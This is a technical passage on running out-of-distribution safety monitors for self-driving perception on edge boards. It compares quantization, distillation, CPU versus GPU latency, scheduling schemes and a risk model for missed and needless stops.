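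1. Export the trained PyTorch network to ONNX, a common file format for networks.
2. Use Intel's OpenVINO to optimise it and reorder its arrays into the layout that TensorFlow expects.
3. Quantize it with TensorFlow Lite, using the monitor's training images to choose the ranges.
4. Compile the result for the Edge TPU.

They put two earlier kinds of VAE monitor through the same process. The times include preprocessing.

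| Monitor | FP32 on the Pi's CPU | INT8 with the Edge TPU | Model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical flow, two encoders | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 → 2.4 MB |
| Single images, encoder only | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 → 3.7 MB |
| Single images, encoder and decoder | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 → 25.5 MB |

The third monitor became 42% slower because the Edge TPU could not run most of the decoder, so intermediate results had to be sent back to the Pi over a USB 2.0 cable. In the first monitor, the networks ran 4.4 times as fast, but optical flow still took 31.7 ms on the CPU, so total time fell by a factor of only 2.6.

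These speedups reflect both a change from 32 to 8 bits and a move from a CPU to an accelerator, so they cannot show how much time INT8 would save on a single processor.

Detection got slightly worse in all three monitors. Feng and colleagues say the loss is larger than usual for image classification, where Inception V4's accuracy drops only from 80.1% to 79.5%. They suspect the cause is the last step, which converts the integer outputs back to real numbers to calculate the score.

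### Why monitors are sensitive to small shifts

A classifier's answer changes only if a different class gets the highest score, but a monitor compares a score with a fixed threshold, so a small shift in every score changes how often the alarm sounds.

Suppose the scores of normal frames follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the scores of rainy frames follow a similar curve centered around 1.8. A threshold of 1.465 gives false alarms on 1% of normal frames. The table shows what happens if quantization moves every score by the same amount.

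| Shift | Alarms on normal frames | Alarms on rainy frames | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.2% | 88.0% | 0.998 |
| None | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 |
| +0.1 | 3.4% | 98.5% | 0.998 |

At 20 frames per second, the upward shift raises false alarms from 12 to 41 a minute, and the downward shift more than doubles the share of rainy frames that the monitor misses. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Similarly, the reachability network's error doubled, but the correlation between its scores and the correct ones fell only from 0.999 to 0.996.

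Rounding can also break the VAE's score, because the KL formula takes the logarithm of the variance σ². If the encoder outputs σ² in steps of 0.01, a variance of 0.004 rounds to zero and its logarithm is undefined. The encoder can avoid this by outputting ln σ² directly or by keeping its last layer in floating point. The layer is small, so keeping it in floating point adds little computation or memory.

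Quantization can also damage the order of the scores while barely changing accuracy. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compared FP32 and INT8 versions of four image classifiers. Wide ResNet-50 lost 1–2% in accuracy but 8% in AUC (the same measure as AUROC), the largest AUC loss of the four. Moving the threshold cannot recover this loss, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

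Quantization can improve detection. In *Breaking the Bias* (2024), it raised the average AUROC of a detector for faulty industrial parts by 1.79%. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 quantization methods on ten networks that match images with text. Detection of out-of-distribution images improved for some combinations and got worse for others, so developers have to test their own monitor.

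### Repeating the detector calibration

As after any rebuild that changes the outputs, the developer has to replace the stored reference scores and the alarm threshold after quantization. This is separate from quantization calibration, which only chooses the scales. A sensible order is:

1. Choose the scales, then compile the network.
2. Run the compiled file on the target board with a separate set of normal images, and store the scores.
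3. Set the threshold for the intended false-alarm rate.
4. Measure the alarm rate on further normal and rainy images, and compare it with the floating-point monitor's on the same images.

The second step needs new images because the ranges already fit the images used in the first step. New images may cause more clipping, so reusing the old ones could make the monitor look steadier than it is.

The effect of quantization also depends on the target board. *EdgeZSAD* (2026) runs an anomaly detector with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations on a neural accelerator. In a CPU simulation, quantization changed the output of the network's first block by 0.9%. On the chip, the change was 3.5% because the hardware converted some of the 16-bit values to 8 bits. Choosing a range specifically for those values reduced the change to 1.3%.

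If the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate using 2,000 independent normal images, about 20 of them lie above it, and the true rate could be from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 2,000 frames from one drive give a much less precise estimate than 2,000 independent images.

It also helps to know which decisions quantization could have changed. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) runs the original and quantized versions of a search model on the same unlabelled inputs, and uses the differences to decide when to trust the quantized model's top result. For a monitor, the developer could measure how far quantization shifts the score on each of 2,000 normal images, then sort the shifts from smallest to largest. A new normal image has at most a 1% chance of a shift larger than the 1,981st. If a frame's score is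 further from the threshold than that shift, the original and quantized monitors will almost always make the same decision. The guarantee covers only images like those 2,000, so it does not extend to heavy rain.

Recalibration can take very little work. Bouguerra and colleagues adjusted a single number, the scale of the network's outputs, on sample data after quantization. The average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original FP32 networks. This comparison favors quantization because the FP32 networks kept their original scale.

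### When the main network is quantized too

A monitor should raise an alarm in conditions that make the main network unreliable, and quantizing the main network can change which conditions those are. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reduced the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits. DeiT-Small's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean images, and from 39.5% to 33.8% on images with severely altered contrast.

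ResNet-50 barely changed in the same tests, but that is weak evidence of robustness. Its size fell only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so most of its weights cannot have been stored in 4 bits.

Bouguerra and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy under artificial noise, blur and weather rising by an average of 8.9% relative to FP32. They used 8 bits instead of 4, and counted only quantized networks whose accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by less than 2%. Neither result is enough to predict how a particular object detector will perform in rain. If the quantized detector starts missing pedestrians in lighter rain than before, the monitor needs a lower threshold even though it has not changed.

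### Smaller inputs and half the network

The robot car's encoder needs about 1.17 billion multiplications per image, and the second convolution accounts for 79% of them. Halving the image's width and height cuts the total to 0.29 billion. It also cuts the number of weights from 8.8 million to 4.0 million, because the first fully connected layer has a quarter as many inputs. But a streak of rain two pixels wide shrinks to one pixel, and the monitor may depend on that detail.

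Feng and colleagues instead shortened the time span their input covered. The original monitor used six consecutive flow fields and took about half a second on the Raspberry Pi, so they cut the input to one flow field. They tested both versions on simulated hazards such as crashes and pedestrians stepping into the road, with thresholds that caught 95% of the hazards. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 79% with six flow fields to 37% with one. This loss was much larger than the loss from quantization, and a developer who checked only the quantization step would have missed it.

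If the latent code alone detects anomalies well enough, dropping the decoder also saves a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a workstation, where the decoder-based one took 12.5 ms per inference and the encoder-only one took 6.9 ms. When both caught 95% of the real driving frames with artificial rain added, 65% of the decoder-based monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 50% for the encoder-only monitor. Their latent codes also differed in size, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap.

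### Reading features the main network already computes

A monitor can avoid most of its own computation by using the main network's activations. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) sum the activations in each channel of a layer, then record percentiles of those sums, such as the median and the maximum. They first find the lowest and highest value of each percentile on normal training images. At run time, the monitor converts each percentile to a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds 0.5 when the percentile is outside this range. A small decision tree uses these numbers to decide whether to raise an alarm.

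The full version for the object detector YOLOv3 used 825 percentiles from 75 layers. A version using two percentiles from two layers worked nearly as well. 93% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors. One of the two layers usually had to be near the end of the network to catch memory faults in late layers, and the other in the first half to recognise faults in the image.

| Main network | Extra inference time |
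| --- | --- |
| Object detectors | 0.3–1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.7% |
| AlexNet | 53.8% |

The measurements come from a desktop with an RTX 3090, running PyTorch in FP32. On a Jetson, TensorRT may merge layers whose outputs the monitor reads, and keeping those outputs available could slow the main network.

The method also has a narrower purpose than a general OOD detector. Geissler and colleagues trained the decision tree on noise, blur, low contrast and flipped bits in memory, and counted a fault only if it changed the main network's output. The monitor might therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. It reads a layer near the end of the main network, so if that network runs late, the monitor does too. Quantizing the main network changes its activations, so the normal ranges would need to be measured again and the decision tree retrained.

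### Training a small network to imitate a large one

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). In December 2025, Rahiminasab and colleagues published a distilled encoder for a monitor that identifies whether the rain or the background has changed. The teacher has five convolutional layers and 30 latent dimensions, one of which represents rain and another the background.

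To build a student, they removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons from every layer. They also saved memory by rescaling the convolution's weights instead of using batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output. The student then learned to output the same bell curves as the teacher.

Matching the curves on average might still blur the separation between rain and background, so training adds two constraints. They use pairs of images that differ mainly in one property, such as the amount of rain:

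- The student's rain dimension has to pick up the change as the teacher's does.
- The other dimensions must not start responding to rain.

While the student violates a constraint by more than a set margin, the training software keeps increasing the penalty for it.

The training images came from a driving simulator and showed light and moderate rain in two towns. For the rain test, both heavy rain and dry weather counted as out-of-distribution. Rahiminasab and colleagues timed the networks on the CPU of a 2 GB Jetson Nano because they assumed another network might occupy the GPU.

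| | Teacher | Student with half the neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, rain | 0.97 | about 0.86 |
| AUROC, background | 0.88 | about 0.80 |
| Model size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Average inference time | 131.8 ms | 54.3 ms |

Halving the neurons in two adjacent layers cuts the weights between them to a quarter. The last layer's weights only halve because the latent code keeps its 30 dimensions, so the whole model shrinks by a factor of 2.8 rather than 4.

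Rahiminasab and colleagues say that detection performance was preserved, which overstates the result. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For rain, the chance of the wrong order rose from 3% to about 14%. Most of that loss came early. The rain score stayed fairly stable until they had removed 70% of the neurons, and the background score until 50%.

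The paper also derives a theoretical limit on how much worse the student's training objective can be on new images than on the training images. This objective measures how closely the student imitates the teacher, so the limit doesn't apply to how many rainy images the student misses. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that two quantities in their analysis are impossible to calculate in practice.

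A distilled monitor, like a quantized one, needs its own detector calibration. It may also still be too slow. At 20 frames per second a new image arrives every 50 ms, and the half-size student would fall behind on the Nano's CPU even with no other program running. Eight-bit arithmetic might make it fast enough, but all the student's reported results are for 32-bit numbers.

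## Floating-point inference on the GPU or 8-bit inference on the CPU

Rahiminasab and colleagues timed their distilled monitor on the Nano's CPU because another network might occupy the GPU. Whether the monitor runs slower on the CPU depends mainly on its size. A GPU calculates much faster than a CPU, but each GPU inference also takes a fixed amount of time to copy the image and launch the kernels. A very small network can finish on the CPU before the GPU starts calculating.

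### The break-even point

In the simplest model, a network needs W multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). The GPU performs S_G of them per second, the CPU performs S_C, and the fixed cost is F:

GPU time = F + W/S_G

CPU time = W/S_C

The two times are equal when

W = F / (1/S_C − 1/S_G).

If the GPU has an illustrative fixed overhead of 5 ms and performs 200 billion multiply-adds a second, and the CPU performs 20 billion, the break-even point is 111 million multiply-adds, which take either processor 5.6 ms. The table applies this model to the robot car's VAE encoder at four input sizes that Yuhas and colleagues used in 2022.

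| Input | Multiply-adds | GPU time | CPU time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 × 29, greyscale | 19 million | 5.1 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 86 × 86, greyscale | 157 million | 5.8 ms | 7.8 ms |
| 212 × 212, greyscale | 943 million | 9.7 ms | 47.1 ms |
| 224 × 224, colour | 1,168 million | 10.8 ms | 58.4 ms |

The GPU's speed hardly affects the break-even point. Doubling that speed lowers it only from 111 million to 105 million, whereas doubling the CPU's speed raises it to 250 million and halving the fixed overhead lowers it to 56 million.

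A fixed overhead of 5 ms is plausible for software that launches every kernel separately. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that a single launch takes about 20 to 100 µs, so 50 launches take 1 to 5 ms. They take longer when more processes run. For a large network, the timing model overestimates the GPU's inference time, because the CPU can queue the next kernel while the GPU is still running the current one.

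Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, ran into this problem on a drone that listens for spoken commands such as "stop". They timed tiny networks on a Jetson Orin NX.

| Network | Parameters | CPU, two threads | GPU, TensorRT in FP16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-ResNet-3 | 57,000 | 2.64 ms | 1.32 ms |
| BC-ResNet-8 | 349,000 | 8.01 ms | 1.45 ms |
| KWT-1 | 558,000 | 6.61 ms | 0.75 ms |

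Without TensorRT, the GPU took 3.4 to 6.7 ms. This was faster than the CPU for BC-ResNet-8, which took 8 ms on the CPU, although Lin and colleagues describe the GPU as slower. TensorRT reduced the fixed overhead enough to make the GPU faster than the CPU in every case, and INT8 brought no further gain.

They still recommend the CPU for the smallest network. Including preprocessing, that network uses 3.2 ms of CPU time in every 100 ms, which leaves the GPU free for the network that finds branches for the drone to prune. The GPU's speed advantage also shrinks in its slower runs, where its 90th-percentile time reached 5 ms.

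### When memory sets the pace

Many layers spend longer fetching data than calculating. If a layer moves Q bytes and the processor can read and write B bytes per second, the layer takes at least

max(W/S, Q/B).

Prashanthi and colleagues applied this kind of model to the AGX Orin and measured a peak memory bandwidth of 164 GB/s. They estimated that ResNet-50 moves 426 MB per image in FP32, which would take 2.6 ms at that bandwidth. The arithmetic would take only 0.6 ms at the GPU's measured peak. All five networks they studied were memory-bound when processing one input at a time, as a monitor does.

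When memory bandwidth limits inference, the gap between the CPU and GPU on a Jetson narrows because they share the same memory chips. Using INT8 on the CPU narrows it further by shrinking the weights it must read. The encoder's largest fully connected layer has 6.4 million weights, which occupy 25.7 MB in FP32, 12.8 MB in FP16 and 6.4 MB in INT8. If bandwidth is the only limit, the CPU in INT8 needs a quarter of the GPU's memory read speed to match the GPU in FP32, and half to match it in FP16.

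Abstreiter and colleagues found the same effect with language models on the Orin Nano. The GPU was much faster than the CPU at processing the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Its lead was much smaller during answer generation, because the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token. With one 4-bit format, the CPU even generated the smallest model's answers faster than the GPU did.

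In that test, writing speed peaked at four or five threads and fell at six, when the model was using every CPU core and background programs kept pushing its threads off. A developer who runs a monitor on the CPU should leave at least one core for other programs.

### When the processor is busy

If another network is using the GPU, the monitor's longest wait adds to F. In the scheduling example, a detector held the GPU for 70 ms and the monitor had a deadline of 80 ms. The full-size encoder would finish after 70 + 10.8 = 80.8 ms on the GPU, missing the deadline by 0.8 ms. On an idle CPU it would finish after 58.4 ms. A 70 ms wait raises the break-even point from 111 million to 1.67 billion multiply-adds. Splitting the detector into 10 ms pieces lowers it to 333 million.

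Other programs also slow the CPU. If they use a share u of its time, the monitor's speed there falls to about S_C(1 − u). With half the CPU taken, the full-size encoder needs 117 ms, and the break-even point against an idle GPU falls to 53 million. But a busy CPU also launches GPU kernels late, which slows the GPU version somewhat.

### Which CPUs gain from 8 bits

INT8 can make a CPU slower. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 on four CPUs with ONNX Runtime.

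| CPU | 8-bit dot product | FP32 | INT8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortex-A78AE (Jetson AGX Orin) | Yes | 38.5 ms | 18.2 ms |
| Cortex-A76 (Raspberry Pi 5) | Yes | 145.0 ms | 79.1 ms |
| Core i9-10900K (desktop) | No | 9.3 ms | 16.3 ms |
| Cortex-A53 (i.MX8M-Nano) | No | 680.2 ms | 1,123.0 ms |

The first two CPUs have an instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to a 32-bit total in one step. The other two have to widen the numbers first, and this extra work takes more time than the smaller numbers save. The Cortex-A57 cores in the original Jetson Nano also lack the instruction. But Shin tested only one inference engine, and others may have faster 8-bit code for old cores.

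ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds, so the AGX Orin's CPU reached roughly 226 billion a second in INT8, eleven times the illustrative speed. Its GPU is faster too. Chen and colleagues measured 5.14 ms for an 8-bit ResNet-50 on it. If 1 ms of that is fixed overhead, the break-even point is about 290 million multiply-adds. This estimate is rough because the CPU and GPU figures come from different set-ups and small networks rarely run as efficiently as ResNet-50. Still, there is no sign that newer boards have made the CPU pointless for small monitors.

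Orin's GPU can also run INT8, but *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports that INT8 reduced latency on the AGX Orin only when TensorRT received the quantization ranges in a separate file. The small object detector YOLOv8n took 3.01 ms with the separate file and 4.30 ms when the network itself contained steps that convert numbers to INT8 and back.

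An 8-bit monitor may give different answers on the CPU and the GPU. Shin found that the Orin's CPU and GPU, using identical quantization scales, chose different top labels for 39 of 1,000 images, though they agreed on all 1,000 in FP32. Both processors compute the 8-bit products and their 32-bit sum exactly, but their libraries round differently when scaling the sum back to 8 bits. Overall accuracy did not change, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. A monitor that can switch from the GPU to the CPU under load needs a separate detector calibration for each.

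The Orin and Raspberry Pi 5 CPUs ran the same 8-bit code and gave the same result on every image. A team could therefore use a cheaper board to check a CPU monitor's alarms, but not its timing.

### The Jetson Nano study of 2022

Yuhas and colleagues compared the two options on a 2 GB Jetson Nano by running two OOD detectors in FP32 and FP16 on the GPU and in INT8 on the CPU. They also tested a Raspberry Pi 4B with a Google Edge TPU.

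One detector was the VAE encoder, which checked for heavy rain and unusual brightness. The other, an optical-flow monitor like the one from 2021, checked for falling rain and snow. The images came from an 8 m model road with five backgrounds. Software added the weather afterwards, and half of the test images were unusual.

A genetic search chose the preprocessing. It started with five designs, scored each one, then combined and randomly altered the best to make the next generation. Each design specified an image size and a resizing method. Designs for the VAE also specified colour or greyscale, and those for the flow detector specified the number of flow fields, from two to six. The search ran separately for small, medium and large images so that a large, accurate design could not replace a small, fast one.

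The score was the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for brightness and rain, which penalises a detector that is good at only one. With 26 × 26 colour images, for example, the VAE reached 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than chance. The harmonic mean of these two values is 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.66.

The table gives the winners' scores, with the original designs for comparison.

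| Detector and input | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE, 29 × 29 greyscale | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| VAE, 86 × 86 greyscale | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| VAE, 212 × 212 greyscale | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| VAE, original 224 × 224 colour | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Optical flow, 48 × 64 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Optical flow, 96 × 128 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Optical flow, 120 × 160 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
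| Optical flow, original 120 × 160 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |

INT8 slightly raised the small VAE's score but lowered the score of every flow detector, most of all the small one. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that the VAE gained because they recalibrated its detector for INT8. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller VAEs also improved in FP16 without recalibration. The study gives no error bars, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 may be chance. The small flow detector's loss is harder to dismiss. Its score fell from 0.942 to 0.904, which means it ranks an unusual image below a normal one about 10% of the time instead of 6%.

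For small inputs, the 8-bit VAE on the CPU responded faster than both GPU versions, as the break-even model predicts. On the GPU, the VAE was usually slower in FP16 than in FP32, probably because the software spent time converting numbers.

The headline result for the VAE is a 37.5% shorter response time for a 3.5% loss in AUROC. The loss matches that of the 29 × 29 version in FP32 (0.802 against 0.831), which most likely ran on the GPU. The smaller input cuts the multiply-adds by a factor of 62, so a reduction of only 37.5% in response time implies a large fixed overhead. In the simple model, about 62% of the original response time would not depend on the size of the network. That share would include kernel launches and the delay in passing images between programs.

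At full size, the flow detector worked best in FP32 on the GPU, where it scored highest and quantization brought no speedup. It comfortably kept up with 20 frames per second. The 48 × 64 version reached 40 frames per second in INT8 on the CPU. The headline result is a 51.2% shorter response time with a 0.7% loss, which matches the score of the 96 × 128 version in INT8.

Moving the VAE to the Edge TPU also meant changing its activation function, because the Edge TPU could not run the original one. The replacement, ReLU, never outputs a negative number, but the encoder was supposed to output ln σ², which is usually negative. As a result, its latent dimensions stopped separating rain from brightness. Yuhas and colleagues retrained the encoder to output σ² instead, which restored the separation.

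The study has three limitations as a guide to this choice today. The monitor ran alone on the Nano, though it is meant to run alongside other networks. The GPU ran the network in PyTorch without compiling it, so the fixed overhead was higher than necessary. The study also didn't test FP32 on the Nano's CPU, so the speed advantage for small inputs may have come from running on the CPU rather than from using 8 bits.

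### A load test on the Orin Nano

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) added the missing competition in April. The test ran MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, either on the GPU with TensorRT in FP16 or on the CPU with ONNX Runtime in FP32. A medical device running at ten cycles per second would give the model 100 ms per cycle. Each row of the table covers 5,000 inferences per processor.

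| Other load | GPU, mean | CPU, mean | CPU, P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU at 25% | 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU at 50% | 10.6 ms | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU at 75% | 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU at 100% | 10.6 ms | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| CPU at 75%, memory half full, Bluetooth traffic, disk writes | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

Swami stresses the last row, where about a quarter of the CPU inferences missed the budget. But the P99 latency was already over 100 ms when other programs used only 25% of the CPU. At ten inferences per second, a 1% miss rate means one late result about every ten seconds.

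The answers themselves stayed correct. Across 107,500 inferences, no class probability moved by more than 0.025. An accuracy test would have passed both versions.

The CPU slowed down more than simple sharing would explain. If other programs took a quarter of every core, inference time should have risen from 14.5 ms to about 19 ms, not 33 ms. ONNX Runtime normally splits each layer across several threads, so one thread that loses its core delays the whole layer. Swami did not test real-time priorities or report reserving cores for the network, and either should reduce these delays.

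Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with other measurements. The GPU time covers preprocessing and the last step as well as inference. Swami and Chougule measured 1.23 ms for GPU inference alone with the same network on an Orin Nano, which leaves about 9 ms for work that the CPU normally does. Fully loading the CPU did not lengthen those 9 ms at all, which is odd. In that earlier experiment, the undisturbed CPU averaged 171 ms, nearly 12 times the 14.5 ms here. The power mode or number of threads may explain the difference, but neither figure can be assumed to be typical.

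The CPU ran FP32, so the test doesn't show whether INT8 on the CPU would be good enough. The two versions also used different engines, and the CPU timer covered inference only. Suppose INT8 made the network 2.1 times as fast, as it did for ResNet-50 on the same type of core. If all delays shrank in proportion, the P99 latency under the heaviest load would fall from 165 to 78 ms, within the budget. If only the undisturbed time shrank and the waiting time stayed the same, the P99 latency would be about 155 ms.

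### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison would use the same monitor and inference engine throughout, and measure response time from the camera frame to the alarm. ONNX Runtime can run the same network file on the CPU or pass it to TensorRT for the GPU. The experiment needs FP32 and INT8 versions of the monitor on the CPU, and FP32, FP16 and INT8 versions on the GPU. Without FP32 on the CPU, the effect of the number format is mixed up with that of the processor, as happened in 2022.

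Each version should run at three input sizes, one below the expected break-even point, one near it and one above it. Each should also run under five conditions: an idle board, an object detector on the GPU, a busy CPU, heavy memory traffic, and all three loads together. The CPU versions and the thread that launches the GPU kernels should have real-time priority and reserved cores.

That makes 75 combinations. At ten frames per second, running each on 3,000 frames would take 6.25 hours in all. The developer could split the test into 20 sessions, restarting the board between them, and in each session run the combinations in random order for 150 frames each, so that one unusual session could not decide the result. If a combination never missed its deadline, its miss rate would be below 0.1% by the 3/N rule, provided the runs were independent.

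The same experiment should also measure detection quality. The developer would calibrate the detector separately for each version, then compare how many rainy images each version catches at the same false-alarm rate. The experiment should also measure the object detector's response times, since a monitor on the CPU might delay the object detector's preprocessing more than a monitor on the GPU delays its inference.

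### Dividing a network between the processors

A network can be split between the CPU and GPU. *Pipelined Data-Parallel CPU/GPU Scheduling for Multi-DNN Real-Time Inference* (Xiang and Kim, 2019) presents a scheduler called DART, which groups processors into nodes. For example, one node might contain two CPU cores, and another the GPU and the CPU core that launches its kernels. DART then divides each network into stages of consecutive layers and assigns them to nodes so that the busiest node has as little work as possible.

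Suppose the GPU is 60% busy and a CPU node is 10% busy. Running a new network entirely on the GPU would raise the GPU's load to 80%. If half of the network's GPU work moved to the CPU node, where it took up 40% of the node's time, the GPU would be 70% busy and the CPU node 50% busy. DART would choose the split. The network takes longer to execute this way, but every network that needs the GPU spends less time in the queue.

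Each move to the GPU adds copying time, so keeping neighbouring layers on the same processor saves time. Passing work between CPU nodes is fast, and took at most 0.1 ms on a Jetson TX2, an older board.

In a test with seven competing tasks on that board, the longest response time of the least urgent real-time task was 89.9% shorter than when everything ran on the GPU. The largest published reduction, 98.5%, comes from a comparison in which the less urgent networks processed images in batches of 32. DART also gave urgent kernels priority on the GPU, so the split accounts for only part of each reduction.

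Xiang and Kim describe the response times as guaranteed, but they base the guarantee on the longest execution times they measured and don't account for competition for memory. DART's reaction to an overrun is also risky for a safety monitor, which could lose its priority just when the board is busiest. If a layer takes longer than ever before, DART immediately moves the task to the low-priority group and restores it only after checking that all deadlines can still be met with the new time.

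*LaLaRAND* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) went further and assigned each layer separately, using FP32 on the GPU and INT8 on the CPU. On a Jetson Xavier, two of the four networks took 267 and 297 times as long on the CPU as on the GPU in FP32. INT8 reduced those ratios to 5.1 and 5.5. Eight-bit arithmetic alone can't explain a 50-fold gain, so PyTorch's FP32 code for those networks must have been very slow on that CPU. For the other two networks, INT8 was two to three times as fast as FP32, which is much closer to Shin's result.

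The reason to split a network by layer is that the GPU speeds up some layers far more than others. In SqueezeNet, an image classifier, the CPU took 1.4 times as long as the GPU for the first layer and 23 times as long for the second. LaLaRAND first assigns every layer to the GPU. If any task would miss its deadline, LaLaRAND starts with the most urgent task and moves its layers to the CPU one at a time, choosing the layer that adds least to that task's response time. It makes a move only if that task and all more urgent ones still meet their deadlines.

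LaLaRAND therefore delays the most urgent network, within its deadline, so that the others can finish sooner. In one test with four networks, the longest response time of the most urgent one rose by a factor of 1.4, while that of the least urgent fell from 548 to 302 ms, within its 320 ms deadline. In simulated workloads, LaLaRAND could schedule 56% more sets of tasks than DART and 80% more than the GPU alone. A safety monitor would often be the most urgent task, so it would respond later to let the object detector finish sooner, but it would still meet its deadline if the measured execution times hold.

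Accuracy is a bigger worry, because quantizing just one late layer of SqueezeNet lowered it by 29.6 percentage points. When the assignment of layers to the CPU and GPU was fixed, the networks lost 5.3 to 18.2 points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues reduced the loss to at most 0.4 points by moving sensitive layers back to the GPU whenever another job finished early.

Splitting a network between the CPU and GPU works well for a classifier. In a monitor, the number format of some layers would change from frame to frame with the load on the board. The same image could then score above the alarm threshold when the GPU is lightly loaded and below it when the GPU is busy. One set of reference scores cannot cover both cases, and a split monitor also stops working if either processor fails. Splitting suits the object detector better, if its accuracy holds up, and the monitor can stay on one processor.

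### Choosing a processor

Running the monitor on the CPU makes it independent of GPU faults and delays, and separates it from the detector more completely than any GPU partition does. This independence can matter more than a few milliseconds of latency.

The table gives a starting point for each case. "Small" and "large" mean well below and well above the break-even point on the developer's own board. In the illustration, that point is 111 million multiply-adds. The third column shows whether the monitor has to keep working when the GPU fails or stalls.

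| Monitor | Busier processor | Independence needed? | Start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | GPU, or neither | Yes or no | INT8 on reserved CPU cores |
| Small | CPU | No | FP16 on the GPU, compiled with TensorRT |
| Small | CPU | Yes | INT8 on a reserved core, with other programs moved off it |
| Near break-even | GPU | Yes or no | INT8 on reserved CPU cores |
| Near break-even | CPU, or neither | No | FP16 on the GPU |
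| Near break-even | CPU, or neither | Yes | INT8 on reserved CPU cores, if the slowest runs meet the deadline |
| Large | CPU, or neither | No | FP16 on the GPU, with high priority |
| Large | GPU | No | The GPU, with the detector cut into pieces |
| Large | Either | Yes | A smaller monitor on the CPU, or a separate accelerator |

Two entries depend on the board. On the original Nano, FP32 may be faster than FP16 on the GPU. On a CPU without 8-bit dot products, the developer should time both FP32 and INT8 before quantizing.

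Orin's DLA could serve as the separate accelerator in the last row if it can run the whole monitor. In the speed-sign experiments, the DLA ran YOLOv8n in 3.62 ms without launching a kernel for each layer, while the fastest GPU version took 3.01 ms. Thor has no DLA, so a team that plans to move to it would do better to shrink the monitor until it fits on the CPU.

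## Choosing the monitor and the monitored network together

When the monitor and the object detector share a GPU, the detector can't use the time that the monitor takes. A larger monitor may recognise rain better but make the detector miss its deadline, which may leave the car less safe than it would be with no monitor.

To compare designs, a developer needs one score that counts wrong and late answers from both networks. In their emergency-braking study, Yuhas and Easwaran used risk, the probability of each failure times its severity, added up over all failures:

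R = Σ P(E_i) S(E_i).

Their car can fail in two ways. A missed stop has severity 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision. A needless stop has severity 1, because the car behind may run into this one. The risk per camera frame is therefore

R = 3 P(missed stop) + P(needless stop).

### Risk with and without a monitor

Without a monitor, the car misses a stop when there is an obstacle and the object detector either overlooks it or answers late. Call this event D. The car stops needlessly when the detector raises a false alarm on a clear road, event F. So

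R_without = 3 P(D) + P(F).

With a monitor, a missed stop also requires the monitor to be silent, meaning that it answers "clear" or answers late. But any alarm from the monitor on a clear road now causes a needless stop. Let A be an alarm that the monitor raises on time. Then

R_with = 3 P(D′ and not A) + P(clear road and (F′ or A)).

The primes indicate that the detector's own failure rates change when it shares the GPU. The monitor is worth adding if it causes fewer than three needless stops for each missed stop it prevents.

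A late answer on a clear road does no harm in this model, because the car discards it and correctly keeps driving. Yuhas and Easwaran count every late answer in the baseline as a missed stop, but with a monitor they count a late answer only if an obstacle is present. This overstates the baseline's risk by 0.03 for each percentage point of frames with a late answer on a clear road.

### An accurate late monitor and a weaker punctual one

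Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car records 1,000 frames, 200 of them with an obstacle. The detector misses 30 obstacles and raises 8 false alarms. The first of two monitors is accurate but late on 60% of frames, and it uses so much GPU time that the detector is often late too. The second is less accurate but small and always on time. No two false alarms fall on the same frame.

| | No monitor | Accurate, often late | Weaker, on time |
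| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector failures the monitor flags, if on time | – | 90% | 70% |
| Clear frames the monitor flags, if on time | – | 2% | 4% |
| Obstacles the detector overlooks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Obstacles on which the detector is late | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Missed stops | 40 | 51.2 | 13.5 |
| Needless stops | 8 | 14.4 | 40 |
| Risk per frame | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.081 |

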